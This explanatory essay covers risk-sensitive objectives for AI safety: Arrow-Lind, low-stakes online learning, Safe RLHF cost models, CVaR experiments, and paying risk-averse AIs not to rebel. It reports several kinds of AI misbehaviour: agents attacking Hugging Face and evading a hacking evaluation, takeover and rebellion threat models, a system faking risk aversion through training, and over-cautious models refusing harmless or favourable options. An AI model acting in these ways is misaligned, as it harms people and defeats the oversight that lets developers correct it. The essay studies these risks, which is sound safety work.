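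Models trained on the same data can fail together because that data has gaps. Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026), in *Monoculture Robust Learning*, ask whether a single dataset can produce several accurate models that rarely all fail on the same input. Retraining with new random choices can help if failures come from randomness in the training algorithm. It doesn't help if the data contain no members of a rare group, because every model then lacks the evidence needed to recognise them. For example, all the banks that train on one dataset might reject the same creditworthy applicants.

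If the group makes up a fraction p of the population, a sample of 1/p people has about a 37% chance of missing it entirely. Reducing that chance to 1% takes 4.6 times as much data, and reducing it to 0.01% takes 9.2 times as much.

Agents can also fail together because they communicate. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports that METR found about 700 agents took part in an unsanctioned attack over six days, and that about 1,200 exchanged messages about getting past a hacking evaluation.

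### Spreading a loss over many people

Economists have an argument for ignoring risk when many people share it. In *Uncertainty and the Evaluation of Public Investment Decisions* (1970, reprinted 1974), Arrow and Lind accept that individuals are usually averse to risk, but argue that a government can often judge a public project by its expected return. Gardner explains in *The Arrow-Lind Theorem in a Continuum Economy* (1979) that this result comes from dividing each project's risk among many people, not from pooling many projects whose gains and losses offset each other.

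Suppose a project's return is normally distributed with a standard deviation of $100 million. It is shared equally among n people, each of whom would pay 0.00005 times the variance of their share, in dollars, to eliminate the risk. With 10,000 people, each share has a standard deviation of $10,000, and each person would pay $5,000, or $50 million in total. With 100 million people, each share has a standard deviation of $1, and they would pay $5,000 in total. The variance of each share falls with the square of n, while the number of shares grows in proportion to n, so the total cost of the risk approaches zero as n grows.

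An AI developer could argue in the same way that if a system imposes small losses on millions of users, its expected cost is all that matters. But Foldes and Rees (1977), in *A Note on the Arrow-Lind Theorem*, list the conditions for this result, and a failure shared by many copies of one model can violate all of them:

- The government first collects all gains and pays for all losses. It cannot do this for deaths or other harms that money does not undo.
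- The return is independent of each person's other income. This fails if a person's bank, hospital and employer all use the same model, because one flaw could affect their savings, care and job at once.
- Each person's share approaches zero as the population grows. This fails when a few people bear most of the harm, and also when the harm affects everyone in full.

Foldes and Rees give public goods as an example of the last problem, because their benefits grow with the population instead of being divided among its members. A catastrophe that threatens everyone's life is the harmful equivalent. Foldes and Rees also mention projects whose scale has to grow with the population, as happens with AI systems that make more decisions as they gain users. They conclude that the theorem applies only in extremely restricted circumstances.

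Magill (1984), in *On the Arrow-Lind Theorem*, worked out the cost of risk that remains when the second condition fails because a common factor, such as the business cycle, affects both the project and people's incomes. In the example above, suppose each person's income has a standard deviation of $5,000 and a correlation of 0.3 with the project's return. Spreading the project over more people then lowers the total cost of the risk towards $15 million, but not below it. If people's incomes tend to rise when the project does badly, the project acts as insurance and is worth more than its expected return.

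The $15 million arises because people lose money on the project when they are already poorer and each dollar matters more to them. Magill derives this amount from ordinary expected utility, so a developer can add it to the price of a joint failure without using CVaR.

### When retraining can correct mistakes

A deployed system may be retrained as it goes, so early failures can be lessons for later decisions. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano used this idea to define a "low-stakes" setting, in which no small number of decisions matters much. Only average behaviour over long periods then counts, where "long" means much longer than it takes to gather new data and retrain. Christiano compares a system with an aligned one, using four quantities:

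- T is the number of decisions the system makes.
- U_t(y) is the expected utility if the system gives output y at decision t and is aligned from then on.
- ρ is the most that the choice of output at a single decision can change U_t.
- k is the delay, counted in decisions, before a model trained on new data can be put to use.

The goal is for the system's total utility over T decisions to fall short of an aligned system's by at most a constant times ρk√T. Because √T grows more slowly than T, the average shortfall per decision approaches zero as T increases.

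The argument is simplest when k is 1. We can start with a system that is aligned throughout and replace its outputs one at a time, from first to last, with the actual system's. Each replacement changes expected utility by the amount the new output falls short of the aligned one. The total shortfall is therefore the sum of T separate shortfalls, each at most ρ. Gradient-based online learning, which updates a model after each decision, is known to keep such a sum within a constant times ρ√T when losses are convex.

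Neural networks do not have convex losses, so Christiano argues only informally that they should achieve something similar relative to the best model training can find. The argument also assumes that the developer can measure U_t accurately. If so, the developer need not predict deployment shifts, because the system will adapt to each one after doing badly for a while.

Suppose ρ is 1, k is 10 and the constant is 1. The shortfall is then at most 10,000 over a million decisions, or 0.01 per decision. Over 100 million decisions, it is at most 0.001 per decision. Now suppose each of a million decisions is worth 1, but a single bad one can destroy the value of all of them. Then ρ is a million and the bound is 10 billion, which is true but uninformative because only a million can be lost. Christiano describes ρk as the total damage the system can do before retraining, and the bound is useful only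 if that damage is small compared with everything at stake.

The delay k grows with the number of copies in use. If copies of a model make a million decisions a day and retraining takes a day, k is a million, and a shared flaw can affect all of those decisions before anyone corrects it. Since T decisions can lose at most ρT, the bound rules out nothing until T exceeds k², which would take about 2,700 years at this rate. The figure is this large partly because the bound is loose. Developers can reduce k by releasing a model to a few users first or stopping it as soon as a problem appears, and can reduce ρ by limiting what any single decision can do.

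Low stakes do not guarantee safety. Christiano points out that even if every large change took thousands of small steps, AI systems could still make the world much worse if people did not understand what each step did.

### Why high stakes require extreme reliability

When a single decision can cause irreversible harm, even a risk-neutral objective requires the system to avoid that decision almost every time, provided the harm is costly enough. Suppose each decision is worth 1 and a catastrophe costs 1 billion. To keep the expected cost of catastrophes to no more than 1% of the benefit, the system can cause at most one per 100 billion decisions. If a catastrophe cost only 100, the same rule would allow one per 10,000 decisions.

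The loss from an irreversible harm also depends on when it happens. Suppose a system would make a million decisions worth 1 each, and a catastrophe would wipe out the value of the current decision and all later ones. The loss would be a million if the catastrophe happened at the first decision, but only 1 if it happened at the last. Christiano's U_t accounts for this difference because it measures a decision's effect on everything that follows.

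Training and testing can't confirm such a low failure rate. Even if tests were independent, a developer would need about 300 billion without a catastrophe to put the rate below 1 in 100 billion with 95% confidence. If a smaller set of tests contains no catastrophe, CVaR treats the risk as zero, just as the average does. The developer has to search for rare failures, prove that they can't happen, or prevent the system from taking irreversible actions.

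### Different reasons to assume the worst

People who work on AI safety often assume that whatever can go wrong will go wrong. The researcher Buck Shlegeris argues that they have several reasons for this and often confuse them with one another. The last column of the table covers what each reason implies for a developer.

| Reason | Example | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| An opponent is looking for weaknesses | A misaligned AI seeks a harmful action that its reviewers will miss | A search for failures, or a proof that there are none |
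| Most of the possibilities are bad | Most models that training could produce are misaligned | A higher probability of failure in the expected cost |
| The solution should work in general | Cryptographers assume that someone is reading every message | A proof |
| Work may have more effect in worse scenarios | A researcher who expects things to go well studies cases where they don't | A choice of research project |
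| Many unlikely problems could each cause disaster | Someone infiltrates the team that labels the training data | A search across many kinds of failure |
| Plans usually go worse than expected | A safety project takes longer than its schedule allows | A higher probability of failure in the expected cost |

Shlegeris admits confusing the first two reasons. A misaligned AI that wants to escape detection will use whatever strategy its developers have left open, so blocking half of its strategies may help very little. The training algorithm has no such aim, so if half the models it could plausibly produce are aligned, the developer has about an even chance of getting one, and doubling the share of aligned models would be a great improvement.

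The fifth reason is that small risks add up. If there are 100 independent ways to fail, each with a probability of 0.5%, the chance that at least one happens is 39%. An expected-cost calculation that includes all 100 already reflects this. Leaving out most of them because each seems far-fetched would be an error in estimating the probability of failure.

The fourth reason is also an expected-value argument. Shlegeris supposes that the chance of success follows an S-shaped logistic curve as safety research progresses. The chance then rises fastest at 50%, about 25 times as fast as at 1% or 99%. The AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt replies that this doesn't settle which scenarios to work on, because plenty of researchers may already be working on the 50% scenarios and none on the others.

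None of the six reasons supports a tail objective as it stands. The first comes closest if the opponent's power is limited. Ordinary users pursuing their own goals, for example, run into unusual cases more often than designers expect, even though they aren't trying to break the system. CVaR can cover a moderate increase in such cases, but not an attacker who sends the same trigger every time.

Steinhardt's larger objection is that most worst-case assumptions make the problem impossible to solve. In machine learning, no method can predict well in every conceivable world, because the cases it hasn't seen could always follow a different rule. Steinhardt is more optimistic that assumptions based on evidence will continue to hold as AI becomes much more capable. Researchers can assume the worst about one aspect of a problem and rely on data for the rest, as DRO does, but they still have to choose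 the right aspect. Steinhardt tried making only minimal statistical assumptions and assuming the worst about everything else, and found the resulting method too brittle to use in practice.

Another participant in the discussion replied that whether a worst-case goal is possible depends on the goal. A learner cannot predict well in every possible world, but it can aim to do nearly as well as the best available model in every world, which is the kind of guarantee in Christiano's low-stakes setting. The same commenter hoped that never deliberately killing anyone might also be a reasonable worst-case goal for a system, but did not claim to know that it was feasible.

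## What happens when the costs come from a learned model?

So far the developer has known the cost of each error. But a language model can give too many different replies for anyone to assign a cost to each in advance. Developers instead train a second model on human judgements of harm and use its scores as costs. A tail objective then averages the highest scores, so its usefulness depends on how well those scores measure harm.

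### How Safe RLHF works

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to give replies that people prefer. Annotators compare pairs of replies to the same prompt, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the developer trains the language model to give replies that the reward model scores highly. A single score may not separate helpfulness from harmlessness, because a detailed answer to a question about committing a crime may be both helpful and harmful.

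In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) separated helpfulness from harmlessness. Their annotators ranked replies once for each, and labelled a reply safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories. The researchers trained a reward model on the helpfulness rankings, and a cost model on the harmlessness rankings and safety labels.

Both models use the Bradley–Terry formula, which turns a difference in scores into a probability. If C is the cost score, the probability that annotators judge reply y more harmful than reply z is σ(C(y) − C(z)), where σ(d) = 1/(1 + e^(−d)). A difference of 2 means that they pick y about 88% of the time. For each pair in which y is the more harmful reply, the cost model's training loss is

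−log σ(C(y) − C(z)) − log σ(s_y × C(y)) − log σ(s_z × C(z))

where s is +1 for a reply labelled harmful and −1 for one labelled harmless. The first term moves the two scores apart. The other two push harmful replies above zero and harmless ones below it.

Dai and colleagues' stated goal was for every reply to score zero or less. Reinforcement learning cannot easily guarantee that, so they limited the average instead:

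maximise E[R] subject to E[C] ≤ −d

Here R is the reward score and d is a safety margin that the developer chooses. Training maximises E[R] − λE[C], and raises the multiplier λ whenever the average cost is above the limit. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, call the final λ a "shadow price for harmfulness", meaning the exchange rate between reward and cost scores at which the model just meets the limit. The developer therefore sets the limit and training determines the exchange rate, whereas von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem derives the exchange rate from judgements of how bad the harm is.

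The method greatly reduced common harms. Dai and colleagues ran three rounds of it on Alpaca-7B, a small open model, adding new prompts from adversarial testing in the second and third. The share of replies that annotators considered harmful fell from 53% to 2.5%.

### Why the scores are not prices

Bradley–Terry scores measure how consistently people rank one reply as worse than another, not how much worse it is. Suppose 98% of annotators judge a rude reply more harmful than a polite one, and 98% judge instructions for making a bomb more harmful than the rude reply. Both differences in score are about 3.9. An objective that averages these scores therefore treats a guaranteed rude reply as just as bad as a 50% chance of a polite reply and a 50% chance of bomb instructions. Annotators were never asked to compare those two options, and no developer would consider them equally bad.

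More annotation of the same kind doesn't help. If everyone agrees that one reply is worse, the ranking term in the loss keeps falling as the difference in scores grows, so the final difference depends on the other training data and on when training stops. That difference could be the same for a slightly worse reply and a catastrophic one.

The rankings also don't compare answers to different prompts. Adding 5 to every score for one prompt would leave its rankings unchanged, so we can't tell from them whether the worst answer to a medical question is more harmful than the worst answer to a question about explosives. The safe and unsafe labels partly fix this by giving all prompts the same zero point, but they don't establish how many minor harms are as bad as one grave harm, which correct error costs have to reflect.

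### Good scores that offset bad ones

Suppose 99% of a model's replies score −11 and the other 1% score +89. The average is 0.99 × (−11) + 0.01 × 89 = −10, so the model meets a limit of −10 even though one reply in a hundred is far into the harmful range. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* gives this kind of offsetting as a reason to train on the tail.

If the scores were accurate, the offset would be justified, because moving 99 replies from −10 to −11 would do as much good as moving one reply from +89 to −10. But a harmless reply that scores −11 may differ from one at −10 only in refusing more firmly, which prevents no harm. Counting every negative score as zero would remove the offset and raise the average to 0.89, so the model would fail a limit of zero.

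CVaR removes the offset only if the tail fraction is small enough. At a tail fraction of 1%, CVaR is 89. At 10%, the tail also contains nine harmless replies for every harmful one, so CVaR is (89 − 99)/10 = −1, which is still negative and so still counts as safe.

### Errors in the cost model

Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025) argue in *Certifiable Safe RLHF* that rankings can overwhelm the safety labels when a cost model is trained on both, because k replies to a prompt have k labels but k(k − 1)/2 possible comparisons. In their example, one very safe reply has a fixed score of −0.9, and annotators consistently judge another safe reply slightly more harmful. With five replies there are twice as many comparisons as labels, and the training loss is lowest when the second reply scores about +0.1, which wrongly classes it as unsafe.

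However, the example counts each label only once. The loss that Dai and colleagues give includes both labels again with every comparison, so the number of label terms grows as fast as the number of ranking terms. The second reply's best score is then −0.45, which is on the correct side of zero. The example also depends on holding the first score fixed. If that score could fall too, both replies could score well below zero and still be in the right order.

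The experimental evidence is stronger. Pandit and colleagues found that the Safe RLHF cost model gave high costs to harmless replies containing words such as "dangerous" or "lockpick". One such reply told a novelist that a character can't realistically pick a lock without a lockpick and should call a locksmith. On 1,000 prompts from Pandit and colleagues' test set, the cost model classed only 94 of the Safe RLHF model's replies as safe. Human reviewers agreed with 86 of those, but judged at least 628 of the other replies safe. The results were similarly poor on XSTest, an external set of prompts designed to separate sensitive wording from harmful intent. Dai and colleagues had measured about 86% accuracy on their own data, so the cost model seems to have transferred badly to new prompts.

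Errors in a learned cost model matter more under a tail objective when they affect the replies with the highest cost scores. If harmless replies with alarming words get the highest scores, they fill the tail, and training teaches the language model to avoid those words. *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (2026) makes the general point that CVaR's extra weight on the worst cases magnifies any scoring error concentrated there. If the cost model scores the worst 1% of replies 5 points too low but still ranks them worst, the average is too low by 0.05, CVaR at 10% by 0.5 and CVaR at 1% by 5.

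### Limiting the tail instead of the average

Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, replaced the limit on average cost with one on the whole distribution of costs. They start from first-order stochastic dominance, which compares the new model's replies with the original model's after sorting each set from least to most costly. The new model counts as safer if its cost is no higher than the original's at every position. Any rescaling that preserved the order of the cost scores would leave this condition intact, so a developer wouldn't need prices.

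Few pairs of models satisfy it exactly, so the researchers measured improvement instead:

∫ w(q) × max(0, Q_ref(q) − Q_new(q)) dq ≥ κ

Q(q) is the cost at position q in the sorted list, w(q) is the weight on that position, and κ is the improvement required. Equal weights cover the whole distribution. CVaR at 10% puts a weight of 10 on the worst tenth of replies and zero on the rest.

This version again depends on the scale of the scores, and it counts improvements without subtracting any deterioration. Suppose every reply from the original model scores zero. Under equal weights, the model with 99% of replies at −11 and 1% at +89 then has an improvement of 0.99 × 11 = 10.89, which meets the requirement when κ is 10. It would still meet it if the harmful 1% scored +1,000. The same problem arises with the CVaR weights. If the harmless replies scored −12, the ones in the worst tenth would contribute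 10 × 0.09 × 12 = 10.8, however bad the last 1% was. Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee holds only if no weighted part of the distribution gets worse, and report that such deterioration typically approaches zero by the end of training.

The researchers tested the method on Qwen2.5-3B, a small open language model. They first gave it basic instruction training, then trained reward and cost models on BeaverTails, a dataset with separate human rankings for helpfulness and harmfulness. The original model's average cost was about zero, so they gave the Safe RLHF baseline a cost limit of −10 and set κ to 10 for their own models. They repeated each run with three random seeds.

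The table shows the share of replies to BeaverTails test prompts that the cost model classed as safe, with the standard deviation across seeds. The last column covers HarmBench, a set of prompts written to provoke harmful replies, where GPT-4o-mini judged which of two models' replies was less harmful.

| Training | Safe replies | HarmBench against Safe RLHF: won / tied / lost |
|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF (average cost) | 93% ± 0 | – |
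| Equal weights | 92% ± 5 | 38.0% / 22.2% / 39.8% |
| CVaR, worst 10% | 97% ± 0 | 28.6% / 46.5% / 24.9% |
| Exponentially rising weights | 96% ± 1 | 28.0% / 52.2% / 19.9% |
| VaR, near the worst 10% threshold | 88% ± 10 | 39.6% / 28.6% / 31.8% |

The original model gave unsafe replies 45% of the time, compared with 7% after Safe RLHF and 3% after CVaR training. However, CVaR training reduced average cost from the original model's level by about 8% less than Safe RLHF did. Its replies also won less often on helpfulness, as scored by the reward model.

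The baseline had a lower average cost but more unsafe replies, as one would expect if it had met its limit partly by lowering the scores of replies that were already harmless. A developer who believed the scores measured costs correctly would have to prefer the baseline on cost as well as on helpfulness.

### Did the tail weight cause the improvement?

The 97% figure comes from the same cost model that supplied the training signal. A language model can learn to get low scores from that cost model without becoming less harmful, and this evaluation would not detect the difference. HarmBench is a better test because it used different prompts and a different judge. There, CVaR training won only 3.7 percentage points more comparisons than it lost, which is too little to establish an advantage when the win and loss rates each varied by about 7 points between seeds.

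Besides the tail weight, the baseline and the CVaR model differ in their training algorithm and in the form of the limit. Safe RLHF used PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that trains an additional network to predict rewards, while Chittepu and colleagues used a simpler algorithm without that network.

The equal-weights model is a better control because it uses the same algorithm and type of limit as the CVaR model. It did no better than Safe RLHF on either test, which suggests that the other changes don't explain the rise to 97%. But the equal-weights results varied so much across the three seeds that the difference between 92% and 97% is less than two standard errors. VaR also focuses on the costly end of the distribution, and it gave the lowest average share of safe replies of any trained model.

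The comparison lacks an important control for how strict each limit was. Requiring an improvement of 10 in the worst tenth of replies may be more or less demanding than requiring it on average, so the CVaR model may have been trained under a stricter limit. A developer could tighten the limit on average cost until Safe RLHF also gave 97% safe replies, and then compare helpfulness. If the CVaR model were still less helpful, the tail weight would have no advantage on these measures.

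### Other experiments with generative models

*Risk-Averse Finetuning of Large Language Models* (2025) introduced a method that trains on the lowest-reward replies in each batch. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* used it to train several versions of Pythia-70M, a very small language model, changing only the tail fraction. This is close to a controlled comparison with average cost, which corresponds to a fraction of 1, but the largest fraction used was 0.9. The table shows average safety scores over the worst 20% and worst 80% of replies, where higher is better.

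| Task | Trained at α = 0.1: worst 20% / worst 80% | Trained at α = 0.9: worst 20% / worst 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding harmful replies | 8.48 / 9.14 | 5.57 / 8.74 |
| Avoiding toxic text | −0.105 / −0.086 | −0.292 / −0.094 |
| Writing positive film reviews | 0.66 / 0.79 | 0.29 / 0.89 |

Training on a small tail greatly improved the worst replies. On film reviews, where the score measures how positive the review is, it lowered the score over the broader range, as expected, though results there varied widely between seeds. On the two safety tasks, it did not lower the score over the broader range. If training had found the best model for each objective, the one trained at 0.9 should have been at least as good over the worst 80%, so part of the benefit probably came from how training proceeded. The scoring models were again the ones used in training. The researchers also used a separate language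 model as a judge, but not for this comparison.

The method selects the worst replies to each prompt separately, so it gives no extra weight to dangerous prompts. If 1% of prompts always led to a harmful reply and the rest never did, every reply to a given prompt would cost the same, and the objective would equal the ordinary average whatever the tail fraction.

Liang and Yu (2026), in *Risk-Averse Inference-Time Diffusion Model Alignment with Finite-Sample Guarantees*, made a cleaner comparison using image generators. They left the generator unchanged and altered only the cost that steers its sampling, to combine average cost with CVaR. With no weight on CVaR, the method is the ordinary risk-neutral one. Adding CVaR improved the worst results while keeping average cost competitive. The experiment shows that sampling can control the tail of a cost distribution. Because its costs concerned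 how compressible or attractive an image was, it does not show whether harm scores can be treated as error costs.

Their formula also shows what CVaR does to a price. For a fixed threshold η, a weight v on CVaR and a tail fraction α, a reply with score c has an adjusted cost of

(1 − v) × c + v × (η + max(0, c − η)/α)

With v = 0.5 and α = 10%, each extra point below the threshold adds 0.5 to the cost, and each extra point above it adds 5.5. If the cost model understates the severity of grave harms, the steeper slope corrects in the right direction. But the slope is 11 times steeper because of the values of v and α, not because of any evidence about severity.

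### What CVaR inherits, and how to repair the costs

CVaR can do little to correct a compressed cost scale. If a cost model scores minor errors by models A and B at 1 and their catastrophes at 5, instead of 1 and 10,000, CVaR at 1% is 1.004 for A and 1.0004 for B, compared with 11.0 and 2.0 under the correct costs. B still ranks first, but a small scoring error could reverse the order. Scoring A's minor errors at 0.99, for example, would lower its CVaR to 0.994. The tail contains the catastrophes, but CVaR averages them with thousands of minor errors scored on the same faulty scale.

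The most direct fix is to collect better estimates of how bad each error is. Annotators could judge whether giving one set of bomb instructions is worse than giving 100 or 10,000 rude replies, or what chance of giving the instructions is as bad as the certainty of giving the rude replies. *PKU-SafeRLHF* (2024), a dataset of human preferences for "multi-level" safety training, is a step in this direction, but someone must still assign numbers to severity levels before averaging them.

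Absolute labels are easier to collect. Pandit and colleagues trained a new cost model on 2,500 replies labelled safe or unsafe, with scores between 0 and 1. With this range, a very safe reply can offset almost none of an unsafe reply's cost, and the average score is roughly the share of unsafe replies. They also replaced the changing multiplier with a fixed penalty, which still limits only the average cost and applies only when that average exceeds the limit. They proved that if the penalty weight is at least R_max/ε, where R_max is the largest possible reward, the best model under this penalty exceeds the limit by at most ε.

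Human evaluators compared replies to 1,172 prompts. They judged the researchers' model's reply less harmful 677 times and Safe RLHF's 455 times, and also preferred the researchers' model on helpfulness, by 602 to 503. The researchers say they haven't separated the effect of the new labels from that of the new penalty. Dai and colleagues had found the opposite, that using a safety classifier's raw scores as costs reduced harm much less than using their own cost model. Raw scores have no upper or lower bound, so they can still offset one another, which may explain part of the difference.

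Safe and unsafe labels also leave out severity, as Pandit and colleagues acknowledge. By these labels, Model A fails in 2% of cases and Model B in 20%, and the catastrophes barely affect the comparison. CVaR can't recover severity from these labels, because it never reverses the ranking of deterministic models when all errors cost the same.

To set a separate limit on the frequency of grave harm, the developer only has to distinguish grave harms from everything else. A limit of 1 in 200,000 would allow B and rule out A, whatever scores are given to outcomes in either category. The developer could keep average cost as the objective for the remaining errors. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) describes a training method with a similar goal, which searches for low-reward replies and makes them less likely. The paper points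 out that simple CVaR training discards most of its samples, which at α = 1% means 99 of every 100 replies.

The developer has to measure the frequency of grave harms on fresh data to check whether it is within the limit. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) describes a similar approach for average cost, which trains the model under a deliberately pessimistic limit and then applies a separate safety test to the finished model. Such a test allows for sampling error but not for the cost model's mistakes, which can dominate the result when harms are rare. If a classifier wrongly flags 1% of harmless replies and grave harms occur in 1 in 100,000 replies, it raises about 1,000 false alarms for every real case. The developer would need people to review the flagged replies before comparing the frequency of confirmed harms with the limit.

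## Should the trained system itself be risk averse?

The risk aversion discussed so far is the developer's, and it affects how they combine a model's losses into one objective. A developer can also train the system itself to make risk-averse choices, and can do either without the other.

### Two places for risk aversion

Suppose a system has to choose between $40 for sure and an even chance of $100 or nothing, which is worth $50 on average. The table shows which option it learns to take under three ways of grading its choice.

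| Loss for each choice | Trained on average loss | Trained on CVaR at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 for taking the $40, 0 for gambling | Gamble | Gamble |
| 1 for gambling, 0 for taking the $40 | $40 | $40 |
| 1 for every dollar short of $100 | Gamble | $40 |

In the first row, a system that always gambles has zero loss, so even a developer who uses CVaR ends up with a risk-neutral system. In the second, a developer who only averages losses ends up with a risk-averse one. The developer's objective matters in the third row, where the loss is the shortfall from $100. The sure $40 always falls $60 short, while the gamble falls $50 short on average but $100 short in its worst half, so averaging favors the gamble and CVaR over the worst half favors the sure $40.

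CVaR training of language models changes how the trainer combines reward scores. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* describes a model whose tail fraction can be adjusted on each run, but the risk is still the risk of a low-scoring reply. Such a model could be indifferent to risk when deciding how to spend money.

### Paying a misaligned system to cooperate

Forethought's report *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), by Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill, proposes training AI systems to be risk-averse about resources such as money and computing power. This is meant as a safeguard in case a system turns out misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its developers did not intend. For example, a misaligned system that wants as many paperclips as possible might have a 50% chance of seizing control of the universe's resources. If it is risk-neutral, it will cooperate only if offered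 more than half of those resources. If extra resources matter less and less to it, a small offer may be enough.

The proposed utility function is

u(w) = 1 − e^(−aw)

where w is the system's wealth in dollars, including the present value of future payments, and a determines how quickly extra wealth stops mattering. Utility never exceeds 1. When a is 0.01, $100 has a utility of 0.63, $500 has a utility of 0.993, and the whole universe has a utility of practically 1.

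Suppose this system has a 50% chance of rebelling successfully and would be left with nothing if it failed. If it cooperates, it expects a 51% chance that people will pay the promised amount x, and otherwise it gets nothing. It cooperates if

0.51 × (1 − e^(−0.01x)) > 0.5

which requires x to exceed 100 × ln(51), or about $393. An offer of $394 is therefore enough. If the system discounts future money at 10% a year, that is worth about the same as a wage of 10 cents a day.

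If the probability of payment is p and the probability of successful rebellion is q, the payment has to exceed (1/a) × ln(p/(p − q)). With q still at 50%, raising p to 60% lowers the minimum to about $180, and raising it to 90% lowers it to about $81. If p is no higher than q, no payment is enough when a successful rebellion would bring practically unlimited wealth. The system's trust in the developer therefore matters more than the size of the offer. Forethought still recommends paying tens to thousands of times the minimum, partly because developers might misjudge the system's attitude to risk.

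The value of a doesn't have to be exact. If a is one millionth, the system is almost risk-neutral about gambles of around $1,000, but $3.94 million would still buy its cooperation in the same example. If a is too high, however, the system may choose to steal even a small amount when it is likely to succeed. Suppose it can either steal $10 with a 99% chance of success or cooperate for a 51% chance of $394. It would cooperate if a is 0.01 but steal if a is 0.1.

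### Expected utility on both sides

This kind of risk aversion doesn't conflict with the argument for expected cost, because the system still maximises expected utility and its preferences satisfy all four of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms. Forethought prefers this utility function to theories like Buchak's partly for that reason. The system's choices also don't depend on its existing wealth, so it would not take more risks as it grew richer. If it turns down a gamble once, it also turns down any number of independent repetitions, so it has no reason to become risk-neutral when it learns that many copies of it face the same choice.

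A risk-neutral developer can still have reason to train a system to be risk averse. Suppose a takeover would cost 1 billion, there is a 1% chance that the system is misaligned, and a misaligned system that was risk-neutral would rebel and succeed half the time. The expected cost is 5 million. If risk-aversion training would make half of such systems cooperate, it would save 2.5 million on average. The developer should use it if its total cost, including the payments and any loss of usefulness, is less than 2.5 million.

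Training can also maximise plain average reward. In one of Forethought's methods, the developer leaves the reward unchanged but pays the system so that the utility of its total payments rises in proportion to its total reward. Suppose each unit of reward adds 0.3 to utility, a is 0.01 and the system starts with nothing. Total rewards of 1, 2 and 3 then earn about $36, $92 and $230. A system that maximises average reward is indifferent between a sure reward of 2 and an even chance of 1 or 3. It is therefore indifferent between a sure $92 and a gamble worth $133 on average, so it is risk-averse about money.

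This method works only if the total reward can take more than two values. If a task can only succeed or fail, every system does best by maximising the chance of success, whatever its attitude to risk. Forethought suggests letting the system bet on its own success, which would give it a risk to weigh.

### Where the proposal could fail

A system certain of receiving $800 has a utility of about 0.9997, so it would rebel only if its chance of success were above 99.97%. A very powerful system might be that confident. Forethought therefore presents the proposal as protection against earlier, weaker systems, which could be paid to reveal their misalignment or to help make later systems safe. Even these systems may doubt that they will be paid, because developers control almost everything they see and other people are likely to make them false offers.

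The utility function also falls extremely fast below zero. A loss of 2,000 has a utility of about −485 million, so the system would give up an almost certain gain of any size to avoid a 1 in 100 million chance of that loss. Forethought warns that a system that cared only about human welfare might refuse instructions that slightly raised the risk of a terrible future, or even try to drive humanity extinct to rule one out. It advises developers not to combine this utility function with a goal of maximising welfare without constraints.

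One reader of Forethought's newsletter asked whether the proposal would remove "warning shots", since a system would rebel only once nobody could stop it. The reply was that a system which revealed its misalignment in return for payment would provide a similar warning without the damage. Another critic thought people would take a failed takeover much more seriously than a paid confession, so risk-neutral or even risk-seeking systems might reduce the overall danger. Thornley answered that a system would attempt a takeover only if it had a real chance of success, and that developers would have to accept that chance to get the evidence.

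A third criticism was that developers can pay only for work they can assess, which may exclude much safety research. Forethought suggests paying later, when people can judge the work better. In the 51% example, the promised sum grows to about $633 if payment is delayed five years. Delayed payment gives the system a reason to do work that people will eventually approve of, provided it expects them to still be able to pay.

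Perhaps the hardest objection is that a developer who could reliably make a system risk-averse about resources could presumably give it good goals too, and wouldn't need risk aversion as insurance. Forethought replies that risk aversion is easier to instil, because it is compatible with many different goals and the correct choice between gambles with known odds is simple to calculate. But a system that already has ambitious goals could pretend to be risk-averse until training ends, and Forethought accepts that this would defeat the method. Developers also can't safely train on real opportunities for takeover, so caution learned from small gambles has to carry over to enormous ones.

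### Does caution carry over to higher stakes?

Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026) tested this on Qwen3-8B, a small open model, in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*. They trained it on gambles with prizes of up to $100, using the utility function above with *a* = 0.01. They then had it choose between a likely but modest payment, which stood for cooperation, and a less likely but astronomically large one, which stood for rebellion. The prizes in training and testing differed by up to 98 orders of magnitude.

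| Method | Chose to cooperate at astronomical stakes |
|---|---|
| No risk-aversion training | 2% |
| Training on worked answers | about 70% |
| The same, with some questions where the best options tie | about 70% |
| Training on pairs of better and worse answers | 52% |
| Adjusting the model's internal activations as it runs | 39% |

Tests on a smaller and a larger Qwen model and on two models from other developers had similar results. The range of prizes is less demanding than it sounds. The utility function treats everything above about $1,000 as almost equally good, so a model that had learned it would not need to distinguish a million dollars from any larger sum. The best-trained models still chose the huge prize about 30% of the time. A system with a 70% chance of cooperating at each of ten independent opportunities to rebel would have less than a 3% chance of cooperating every time.

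Zhang and colleagues conclude that the caution doesn't yet carry over consistently enough to be a reliable failsafe. The prizes were also hypothetical, and the prompts stated the odds, so the experiment doesn't show what a capable system would do if it had hidden goals and a real opportunity to pursue them.

In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) described the desired character to the model instead of showing it correct choices. They wrote constitutions, short lists of first-person statements such as "I am risk-averse, not timid", together with the same utility function. They put the constitution in the prompt of one copy of a model and trained a second copy to respond the same way without it. The training situations were open-ended and excluded menus of gambles with stated odds, so the benchmark's format was new to the trained model.

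The results depended on the model family. On the original benchmark, two Gemma models came close to the copies with the constitution in their prompts, while two Qwen models improved much less. When the researchers changed the format, for example by replacing numerical odds with words or removing the menu, the order reversed. The best Qwen versions made the correct choice 90% and 95% of the time, compared with 46–57% for models trained directly on the benchmark. On Gemma, direct training did at least as well. The Qwen figures are for the best of twelve constitutions on each model, so selection probably inflates them somewhat.

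Some training produced too much caution. The larger Gemma model stopped calculating and rejected every favourable gamble in a test of whether it had learned the right degree of risk aversion.

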